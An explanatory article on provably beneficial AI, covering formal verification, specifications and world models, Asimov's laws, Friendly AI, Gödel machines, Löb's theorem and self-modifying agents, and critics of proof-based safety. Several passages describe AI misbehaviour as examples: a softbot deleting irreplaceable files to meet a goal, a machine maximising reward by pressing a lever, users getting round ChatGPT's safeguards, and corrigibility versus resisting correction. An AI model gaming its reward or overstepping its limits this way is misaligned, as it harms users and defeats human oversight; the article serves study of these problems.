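# Provably beneficial AI: the proposals, the objections and the returns of the idea

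## What a proof of benefit would have to show

Provably beneficial AI is the aim of building AI systems with a mathematical proof that they do good, or at least no harm. Researchers have proposed versions of it since the 1990s. The phrase is mostly associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who spoke on it at Oxford in February 2025. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes the goal as AI systems whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees.

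The usual alternative to proof is testing. Developers run a system on many inputs, look for bad behaviour and fix what they find. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970 that tests can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that testers can try only finitely many inputs for a finite time, so the next run may fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example. Evaluators spent months on it, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

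A proof can cover every input at once. Once someone has proved that the square of any even number is even, they don't need to check 1,000,002. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to software. Engineers prove mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

### Proofs are about mathematical objects

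Proving that a program has a property requires describing both mathematically. The description of the property is the specification. If the property concerns the world outside the program, the proof also requires a world model, which describes how the program's outputs change that world. So every guarantee in this field is a claim that a system meets a specification, given a world model.

A machine can therefore fail even when the proof about it is valid. The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that deduction can establish the correctness of a program but not of the physical computer that runs it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack. Suppose an engineer proves from a chip's circuit diagram that no program can alter a certain memory cell. An attacker who rapidly changes the cells on either side can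 still disturb that cell electrically, without writing to it, because the real transistors differ from the ones in the diagram.

A specification can also fail to capture what people want. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished between a machine that malfunctions and one that runs exactly as designed but doesn't do the job its builders wanted.

### Three claims about an insulin pump

Suppose a company makes an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer produce insulin, the hormone that lets tissue take up glucose from the blood. Every few minutes the software reads a glucose sensor and picks a dose, which the pump injects. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, so the company would like a proof that the pump benefits its users, but it first has to decide what that proof must show.

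Someone could try to prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than a set amount of insulin in any hour (the dose claim). They could instead try to prove that the wearer's blood glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre, roughly the lower edge of the healthy range (the glucose claim), or that the wearer is better off with the pump (the benefit claim).

The dose claim follows from the code. Suppose the software keeps a running total, *g*, of the insulin delivered in the past hour, and the limit is *L*. Another part of the software requests a dose *r*, and the pump delivers whichever is smaller, *r* or *L* − *g*. At the start *g* is zero, which is within the limit. If *g* is within the limit before a dose, the dose is at most *L* − *g*, so the new total is at most *g* + (*L* − *g*) = *L*. Between doses, old insulin drops out of the one-hour window, which can only lower *g*. The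 total therefore never exceeds *L*, even if *r* comes from a neural network that nobody understands.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes a real insulin-delivery app that works along similar lines. Its core dosing function takes 25 lines of code, against 1,192 in an existing open-source system. The team rewrote critical parts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and found nine bugs. The bugs were in supporting parts such as user settings, which interacted with the dosing in subtle ways; the core algorithms were all correct. The proof covers the Dafny version, not the app on the phone. The team copied the code across by hand, line by line, and used ordinary tests to gain confidence that the two matched. They also assumed that the phone's operating system, the sensor and the pump hardware worked correctly.

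To prove the glucose claim, the company needs a model of the patient as well as the code, because the same dose can be harmless after lunch and dangerous before a run. As Dalrymple and colleagues put it, without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens as a result. The patient model needs equations, or at least limits, for how food, exercise and insulin change glucose. The patient's current glucose is also uncertain, because the sensor only estimates it. Venugopalan and colleagues represented the wearer's true glucose with a "ghost variable", which exists only in the proof, and assumed that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

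The wearer's body can also behave differently from the model. During exercise it uses glucose without needing insulin, and a misplaced needle can send insulin straight into a vein. The app therefore keeps comparing the wearer's glucose with the model's prediction and stops delivery when glucose drops much faster than predicted. This is a sensible precaution, though it can't remove insulin already in the body.

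A pump that never delivers anything would pass both of these tests as well as any pump could, because it stays under every dose limit and never lowers anyone's glucose. But a wearer with no other source of insulin would soon die. So the benefit claim is a different kind of claim, not just a stricter version of the other two.

### What would count as better off

Proving that a measurement will improve is not enough to prove benefit, even when the measurement is usually a good sign. Doctors track HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin), a blood marker of average glucose over the past few months, and a lower figure is a good sign for most people with diabetes. The ACCORD trial tested the effect of aiming for a lower HbA1c, using several drugs, in more than ten thousand people with type 2 diabetes. One group aimed for a level below 6 per cent and the other for between 7 and 7.9 per cent. *Revisiting clinical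 trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early, after 257 deaths in the strict group and 203 in the other.

The cause of the extra deaths is less clear. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports more severe episodes of low glucose in the strict group, but also later analyses that tied the risk of death to patients' characteristics at the outset, such as a high HbA1c. Under either explanation, proving that a pump lowers HbA1c would not prove that it helps patients. Dalrymple and colleagues connect the general problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy that tracks what people care about in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy.

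Russell starts instead from a person's preferences, meaning their ranking of the ways things might turn out. A utility function, usually called a payoff function in game theory, turns this ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The claim that the pump benefits its wearer then becomes the mathematical claim that the wearer's expected utility is higher with the pump than without it.

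That helps, but it moves the difficulty to the inputs. Somebody has to supply the utility function, or a way for the machine to learn it, and model what would have happened without the pump, which nobody observes. Most AI systems also affect more than one person. In the Oxford talk, by Cheng's account, Russell asked whether a system should serve its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted mixture, how to count future generations, and whether to respect preferences that others have manipulated for their own ends. A proof can't settle these questions, so they have to be answered before it can begin.

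### Beneficence, transparency and controllability

Work on provably beneficial AI mixes three aims. Beneficence means that a system's actions leave people better off by their own preferences or interests. Transparency means that people can inspect and understand why the system acts as it does. Controllability means that people can correct, redirect or switch it off. These aims often occur together, but proving that a system meets one does not prove that it meets the others. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), lists similar aims separately as interpretability, controllability and ethicality, and adds robustness as a fourth.

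An insulin device can help people who have little control over it and no need to follow its reasoning. The diabetes researchers Steven Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested one that sets every dose itself. Wearers can announce a meal as usual, larger or smaller, and can nudge the glucose target, but they cannot set or change a dose. Over 13 weeks their average HbA1c fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent, while it stayed at 7.7 in the group on standard care. They could still take the device off, and 19 of the 219 gave it up early, so this is benefit with little control rather than with none. (After ACCORD, one should also remember that HbA1c is only a proxy.)

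The DAO, an investment fund that ran as public code on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, had transparency without the other two. Anyone could read its rules, and several people who did warned of a flaw days before somebody used it to move out about a third of the fund's money, some $50 million at the time. Programmers had already proposed fixes, but these were waiting for members' approval. The Ethereum community had to alter the blockchain itself to get the money back.

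A system can also be controllable without being beneficial. A pump that delivers whatever dose anyone types in will deliver ten times the intended dose if someone adds a zero by mistake. AI systems that always defer to their developers raise the same worry. The commentary *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* includes the argument that a fully "corrigible" AI, one that never resists correction, is only as good as the people who control it. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues accordingly list not undermining human oversight and acting on good values as separate aims.

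### What "all circumstances" might include

In the most ambitious versions of the idea, a proof of benefit would cover all circumstances. For the dose claim, "all circumstances" can mean all inputs, so the proof would show that the total stays below *L* whatever the sensor reads and whatever dose the software requests. Programmers routinely prove statements like this.

No pump can meet the glucose claim in every conceivable world, because a wearer might inject extra insulin by hand, and then even a pump that is switched off cannot keep glucose above 4. The claim therefore has to name a class of worlds, and the guarantee is only as useful as that class is realistic. The class can still be broad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list a whole set of things people might do, without predicting which they will do, and the proof then has to hold for each of them. Specifications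 that hold in all possible worlds are at the top of their scale of world models. They think that rigour might suit a sensor, but not social life.

Users also differ, even on something as small as low-glucose alerts. Venugopalan and colleagues found that five of their six study participants wanted their own settings. A specification for everybody would have to accommodate such differences and much deeper ones. Dalrymple and colleagues put a specification of everything humans might want, in all contexts, at the far end of their scale.

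A proof of benefit would also have to cover later versions of the system. A proof about this year's software does not automatically carry over to next year's, which matters especially for AI that keeps learning or rewrites its own code. One remedy is to prove something about a part that stays fixed. In *GlucOS*, a simple, fixed controller limits how far the predictive model can stray from it, so the limits still apply when wearers swap in a new model. *GlucOS* reports a test on 21 simulated patients with a model that asked for ten times the right insulin dose. The patients spent 78 per cent of the time in the healthy glucose range with the limits and none without them.

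### How strong a guarantee

"Provably" does not specify how strong the guarantee must be. A proof could give a worst-case guarantee, which holds in every case the model allows, or a high-probability guarantee, which only bounds the chance of a violation. The psychologist Joshua Greene raised this difference when the Future of Life Institute asked researchers about a principle that AI should be "verifiably" safe. He said that verification might be impossible if it means logical proof, but that showing a good outcome is most likely may not be enough when the bad outcome is a catastrophe.

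Small risks also add up. Suppose a proof limits the risk of dangerously low glucose to one in a thousand per night. If the true risk is that high and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one such night in ten years is about 97 per cent. Errors in the model accumulate in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. We can then have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that a property proved over *n* steps holds in the real world, and this bound shrinks as *n* grows.

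An average guarantee is weaker in another way, because it allows extremes that cancel out. A person whose glucose swings between far too low and far too high can have an excellent mean. A long-run guarantee promises only that behaviour will eventually approach the standard as the system gathers data or computing time. Unless it specifies how quickly, the system could still behave disastrously in its first week. All of these guarantees can be rigorous theorems, so the word "proof" should not reassure anyone who hasn't read what the theorem states.

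### Who checks the proof

Proofs about software are long and tedious, and machines now find many of them. The standard way to avoid having to trust these machines is to check their proofs, which is easier than finding them. It takes some effort to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone shown the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Those factors are a proof certificate, a finite piece of evidence that is quick to check. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts only valid proofs.

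In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people need not understand a powerful AI or even the proof it produces, as long as they understand the specification and the proof checker, which may be only a few hundred lines long. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a person writing the specification, an AI writing both the program and the proof, and the checker checking the proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) favours attaching a certificate to each decision, partly because no fixed verifier can certify every safe case.

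However, the checker does not test whether the specification or the model is right. It will accept a valid proof about a pump that delivers no insulin, or about a patient who never exercises. People have to judge the specification and the model themselves, and this gets harder as the claim moves from insulin doses to glucose levels to whether a person's life goes well.

The proposals for provably beneficial AI differ in which of these claims they try to prove. Russell's proposal tries to prove the benefit claim itself, measuring benefit by people's own preferences. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues mostly addresses claims like the one about glucose, which depend on the accuracy of a model of the world. Work on verified software mostly addresses claims like the one about doses.

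## From Asimov's laws to Friendly AI, 1942 to 2014

In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", a story about robots that obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless they break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The laws cause trouble even in the story. As the robotics website Robohub retells it, a robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium, retreats from a dangerous gas, turns back once the danger recedes, and ends up going in circles. The humans in charge free it by putting themselves in danger, so that the First Law overrides the other two.

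Asimov's fictional laws rank a robot's duties, but they don't define harm. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot step in once a machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

### A planner with a "do no harm" rule

The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. In one of their examples, a user tells a "softbot", a software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

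Their method extends classical planning. A classical planner takes a list of facts, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to the goal. If the goal is to free disk space, deleting a file called paper.tex helps achieve it, and nothing makes the planner choose unneeded files instead.

Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every instance of the sentence *C* that was true at the start is still true after each action. For the softbot, *C* could be "*f* has a copy on tape or *f* still exists as a file", for any file *f*. Deleting paper.tex makes the second half of that sentence false, so the constraint fails unless paper.tex has a copy on tape.

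The planner checks every action in this way before adding it to the plan. When it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- **Disavow** the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. Deleting a file that doesn't exist harms nobody.
- **Confront** it, if the action has the bad effect only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
- **Evade** it, by making another part of the constraint true. Here that means copying the file to tape before deleting it.
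- **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Since paper.tex exists at the start and deletion always removes it, only the last two options are open. The softbot must back up the file or free the space some other way. If it can do neither, it refuses the user's order, because *dont-disturb* outranks orders. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

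A weaker constraint, *restore*, lets the softbot make changes as long as it undoes them by the end. For instance, it can decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The user's order overrides *restore*, so the softbot will leave a file uncompressed if the task requires it.

*Dont-disturb* forbids only new violations. If someone's files should be private but one is already public, the softbot need not fix that file. Constraints therefore never contradict one another, because a softbot can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. For the same reason, they guarantee no benefit, like the limits on the insulin pump that never delivers any insulin. Asimov's First Law also covers harm through inaction, and Weld and Etzioni considered adding this. They expected users to find such a vigilant agent extremely annoying, and thought it might spend all its time looking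 for dangers instead of working.

The guarantee also depends on a very simple world model. The planner must know the starting state completely and correctly, only the agent may change the world, and every action must have exactly its listed effects. If a colleague wipes the backup tape, the softbot can destroy the last copy of a document while following a plan that provably satisfies the constraint. Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and thought the most important open question was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They had also considered making an agent prove, in a more general logic of time, that each action was harmless, but they found this elegant idea computationally intractable.

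### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot change its own rules, but Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about AI that could change its rules and might use this ability to become far more capable than people. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. From 2001 he used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that would benefit people and keep that aim as it improved itself.

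Yudkowsky thought that a list of prohibitions would not be enough, because a very capable system could find harmful actions that nobody had thought to prohibit. His 2001 design treated programmers' statements about what is good as evidence about the AI's goal, not as its definition. If a programmer said that an earlier instruction was a mistake, the AI would then have reason to accept the correction. (Russell later built a different proposal around a machine's uncertainty about human preferences.)

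Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divided the problem into three tasks: keeping a goal fixed while a system modifies itself, choosing something good for the system to do, and finding a way to express a goal that doesn't wipe out humanity. He called the last one the hard part. For example, an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He considered keeping the goal fixed "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but in 2013 he published a paper on why it wasn't.

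Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it's in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

In the full proposal, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent. Stopping something would take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict,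 a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky's proposal aims above all at beneficence. It includes some early controllability, through calls to programmers, but little transparency, since he allowed that people today might not understand the wishes of their far more developed selves. For this reason, he gave those wishes more power to veto actions than to demand them.

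Coherent extrapolated volition has an obvious gap as a specification for a proof. The proof would have to be about the procedure that turns facts about people into their volition, and Yudkowsky could say only that this procedure does "something complicated". He admitted that calling a program a volition extrapolator doesn't make it one. Someone could give the same name to a program that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves.

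### Why each rewrite would need a proof

A system that starts with a good goal could still lose it after rewriting itself many times, because the small risks from each rewrite add up. To keep the total risk over a million independent rewrites below 1 per cent, the risk per rewrite would have to be below about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing, however extensive, is unlikely to show that each new version of a complex program meets that limit.

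Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that a Friendly AI would need "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He had explained why in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints. He pointed out that if the axioms behind a proof are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps don't each add a separate chance of failure. He did not claim that a proof is certain, since its axioms could be inconsistent.

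His model was the verification of computer processors. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but that people can choose the intermediate results and have a machine check the proof. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way.

The argument is sound for slips in reasoning about individual rewrites, but it doesn't help with an error that all the rewrites share. If the original goal or the model of the hardware is wrong, the mistake will persist through a million rewrites even if every proof is valid.

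### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a system that works this way. A Gödel machine runs two programs. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. It generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and stops when it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

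*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the old program running).

The right-hand side includes everything the old program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a candidate rewrite has a utility of 10 and the current program, if never rewritten, has 8. If the machine could expect 12 by searching for another hour, after allowing for the time spent searching, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber's "global optimality" theorem follows almost directly. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better, by its utility function, than waiting for an alternative.

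The result is strong, but the quantity it concerns may have nothing to do with people. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever again and again. A short proof can show that it should abandon its slow preparations and start pressing. Whether this benefits anyone depends on who wrote the reward axioms, which the proof does not address. The theorem also concerns expected utility under assumptions about the environment, although Schmidhuber noted that one could use a worst-case measure instead.

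A Gödel machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry us, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, because people often adopt unproved improvements on the evidence that they seem to work.

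Schmidhuber's later work relies on such evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which he co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and others for a 2026 machine-learning conference, studies coding agents that edit their own code without having to prove that an edit helps. The method estimates an agent's potential for further improvement from its descendants' scores on programming benchmarks, because the agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide.

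### Löb's theorem and the trouble with successors

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that does the same. They called this "tiling", after the way identical tiles can cover a floor.

Suppose that an agent uses a formal theory *T*, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes basic arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can inspect the successor's code and prove the following:

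The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.

To approve the successor, it needs to prove something slightly different:

The successor will take an action only if the action is safe.

To get from one to the other, the agent must prove, inside *T*, that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. The logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that this is impossible in general. Let □φ stand for the claim that *T* proves the sentence φ. This claim is also a sentence of arithmetic, because one can code proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem states that **if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ**. In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway.

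The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. By a method of Gödel's, construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent, in *T*, to □*L* → φ, or "if *T* proves *L*, then φ".
2. If *T* proves *L*, then it also proves □*L*, because it can check a proof that exists. From *L* and □*L* together it can derive φ. *T* can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
3. Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □*L* → φ, which is just *L*. So *T* proves *L*.
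4. Since *T* proves *L*, it proves □*L*. With □*L* → φ from step 3, it proves φ.

The argument works for any sentence φ. Let φ be "deleting all the user's files is safe". If *T* included a rule that everything it proves safe is safe, it would include □φ → φ for this sentence, and the four steps would give a proof that deleting all the files is safe. An agent whose theory included this rule could prove any action safe. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem yields another result of Gödel's, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

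The reason for building a more capable successor is that it will find actions the agent cannot foresee, so the agent cannot prove each action safe in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted the agent to reason about the successor's actions in general, without knowing what they would be.

#### Partial repairs

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. If *T*⁺ is *T* plus an axiom that *T*'s proofs are sound, an agent using *T*⁺ can approve a successor that uses *T*. But as Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each successor's theory can then prove strictly less than the one before. An agent that starts with ten extra axioms of this kind has none left after ten generations. Starting with infinitely many doesn't help, because the hierarchy of such theories has no infinite descending path.

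Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. The first is an endless series of theories *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each of which accepts proofs in the next. Without some restriction, *T*₀ could show that its own proofs also work in *T*₁, by adding one to every index. It would then accept its own proofs, and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. To prevent this, *T*ₙ accepts proofs in the next theory only if *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. *T*₀ can verify this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove that it holds for every *n*, which blocks the argument. The drawback is that *T*₀ proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

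The other construction adds an unknown whole number, κ, to the theory. As long as κ is above zero, an agent can accept its successor's proofs after replacing κ with κ − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent concludes that the action is safe for at least κ − 1. People outside the system can see that κ may be arbitrarily large, so the chain never has to end. But it isn't clear what κ would mean to an agent that used it to make decisions.

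These constructions prove that tiling is possible, but they are not designs for a sensible agent. Nik Weaver, a mathematician outside the institute, analysed both in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and suggested a simpler precaution. The successor could be forbidden to act and serve only as a theorem-proving assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

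This suggestion shows how much of the difficulty comes from asking the agent to approve its successors on its own. Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from accepting a particular proof after checking it. If people install a fixed proof checker and require every rewrite to pass it, the AI never needs to prove that the checker is sound, though the people have to believe it is, on whatever grounds they have. The AI can then never improve the checker or the logic behind it, but that seems a fair exchange for keeping a part that people can understand. In 2026, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposed something similar for programs that modify themselves while running, requiring each modification to carry a proof. She thinks that progress in verification and language models makes this worth another look.

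Relaxing the logic too far causes the opposite failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a "procrastination paradox" in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. In this paradox, an agent must press a button at some point, today or later. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and so on, so no version ever presses the button even though each has proved that it will get pressed.

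Logicians have continued to work on the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that don't. Demski's *Understanding Trust* moves from agents that act on proofs to agents that maximise expected utility, and gives basic tiling results for them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that better ways of measuring a proposed rewrite cannot close the gap alone, because it comes from self-reference, not a lack of data. Restricting the setting does close it, for example with a finite list of proposals and a limit on how long each evaluation may run. Real computers have such limits, so the obstacle is more relevant to unlimited trust between agents than to whether a given rewrite can be verified.

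### The critics

Some people who took the risks of advanced AI seriously doubted that proofs could address them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, though he directed only his own project there. In a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that building artificial general intelligence without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race.

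Goertzel accepted that AGI could in principle wipe out humanity, but thought the argument that it was likely to do so depended on shaky premises. He doubted that human values are so fragile that a rough copy of them would lead to disaster. He also expected progress towards human-level AI to be gradual, which would give people time to study early systems.

He then argued that provably safe AGI was probably not feasible anyway:

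- A proof applies to a mathematical computer. Real computers obey physics, and our understanding of physics changes.
- "Safety" and "Friendliness" are vague. People hold their values partly as habits, feelings and memories, which they cannot easily write down as a precise goal. Teaching an AI through interaction may work better, but doesn't lend itself to guarantees.
- An intelligent system with realistic computing power probably has to be somewhat unpredictable. Goertzel had sketched a design of his own, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would use far too much computation to build.

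Goertzel's last point is the most interesting and the least well supported. He cited neuroscience and his own design work, and called it a strong suspicion. An unpredictable component can also operate within a predictable limit, as the insulin pump's dose limit shows, although nobody has found a comparable limit that would ensure a system treats people well.

Goertzel proposed instead to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how their ethics develop, and work out a theory from the results. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, accepted that a guarantee was unlikely and looked instead for ways to improve the odds. They suggested, among other things, teaching AI ethics through rich interaction with people, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. This approach is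 reassuring only if early failures are small enough to learn from, and the two sides disagreed about whether they would be.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different objection in 2012 when he explained why GiveWell didn't recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience to check the argument. He put the chance of catastrophe at over 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world.

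He listed several ways in which this could happen even with an apparently airtight argument. The mathematics might not capture the values the programmers had in mind, or it might capture them perfectly and the values themselves might prove disastrous in an unforeseen way. The utility function might also be fine but the AGI's model of the world wrong, and the error might emerge only after the AGI had made large changes. He also quoted the computer engineer Wei Dai, who noted that cryptographers still published faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Friendliness seemed harder to prove than security, and nobody would have decades to refine the methods.

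All of this reflected Karnofsky's general view that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90 per cent, which is best read as a strong intuition. His list of failures holds up without that figure, and also exposes a tension in the institute's position, since Yudkowsky himself held that a small error in the goal could be fatal.

Karnofsky preferred AI that works as a "tool", like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the user decide whether to drive it. An "agent" would calculate the best action and then carry it out. He thought that a very capable tool would be much safer than any agent, and could help people test ideas about Friendliness before anyone relied on them.

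In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with Google Maps works because drivers know what they want from a route and can judge it at a glance. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and a tool would have to pick out the few that its user needs to see. To do that well, it would need to know what people care about, which is much of the original problem. This is a good reason to think that tools don't remove the need for a specification. But it doesn't much weaken Karnofsky's case for feedback, because a person who reviews one plan at a time can still stop after the first bad one.

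### What MIRI thought proofs could do

In a 2013 piece for MIRI, which he then ran, Luke Muehlhauser agreed with critics that nobody could build an AGI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the specification might fail to capture what people care about and the proof might contain a mistake.

Like Wei Dai, he took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. The proof assumed that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a chosen message would find the system much easier to break. The proof was valid, but its definition of an attack did not cover this one. In 2007 cryptographers published a "provably secure" digital signature, and two years later others showed that they could easily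 break it. Its four-page proof had contained an error that nobody noticed.

Muehlhauser claimed that proofs complement testing and give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. He wrote that MIRI staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and that Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. The institute also did not expect to verify a whole AGI, since perhaps only a top layer that controlled the rest would be simple enough.

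This position is much easier to defend than the one Goertzel attacked, and it answers the charge that the institute was seeking certainty. But Muehlhauser also repeated a slogan that a Friendly AI might work if its designers prove it correct, and definitely won't if they don't. His examples support the first half, but he gave no argument for the second, which is the half Goertzel and Karnofsky disputed.

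### MIRI's change of course

MIRI kept working on the mathematics of self-trust and related problems for several more years. In 2017 it began a new line of research, which it kept mostly private, and in late 2020 it told supporters that this work had largely fallen short of what MIRI had hoped for. Its leaders had come to think that nobody was likely to solve the technical problem before companies built dangerously capable AI.

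In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In August Abram Demski, who had worked on tiling there, announced that he was leaving and looking for funding. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for governments to stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI.

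## Russell's provably beneficial machines, 2014 to 2019

MIRI wanted to prove that a machine would keep its goal. Stuart Russell questioned whether designers should give a machine a fixed goal at all. He wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, so he was partly criticising his own work. Russell (2019) pointed out in *Provably Beneficial AI* that the textbook's first three editions have people give the machine its objective. In the fourth, the objective is hidden from the machine, which has to infer it.

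### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "the standard model" for the approach in which people specify an objective and the machine finds actions expected to achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

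People leave things out of the objectives they give machines. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a delivery company's scheduler that is told only to minimise delivery times will give drivers no time to sleep whenever that saves time. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

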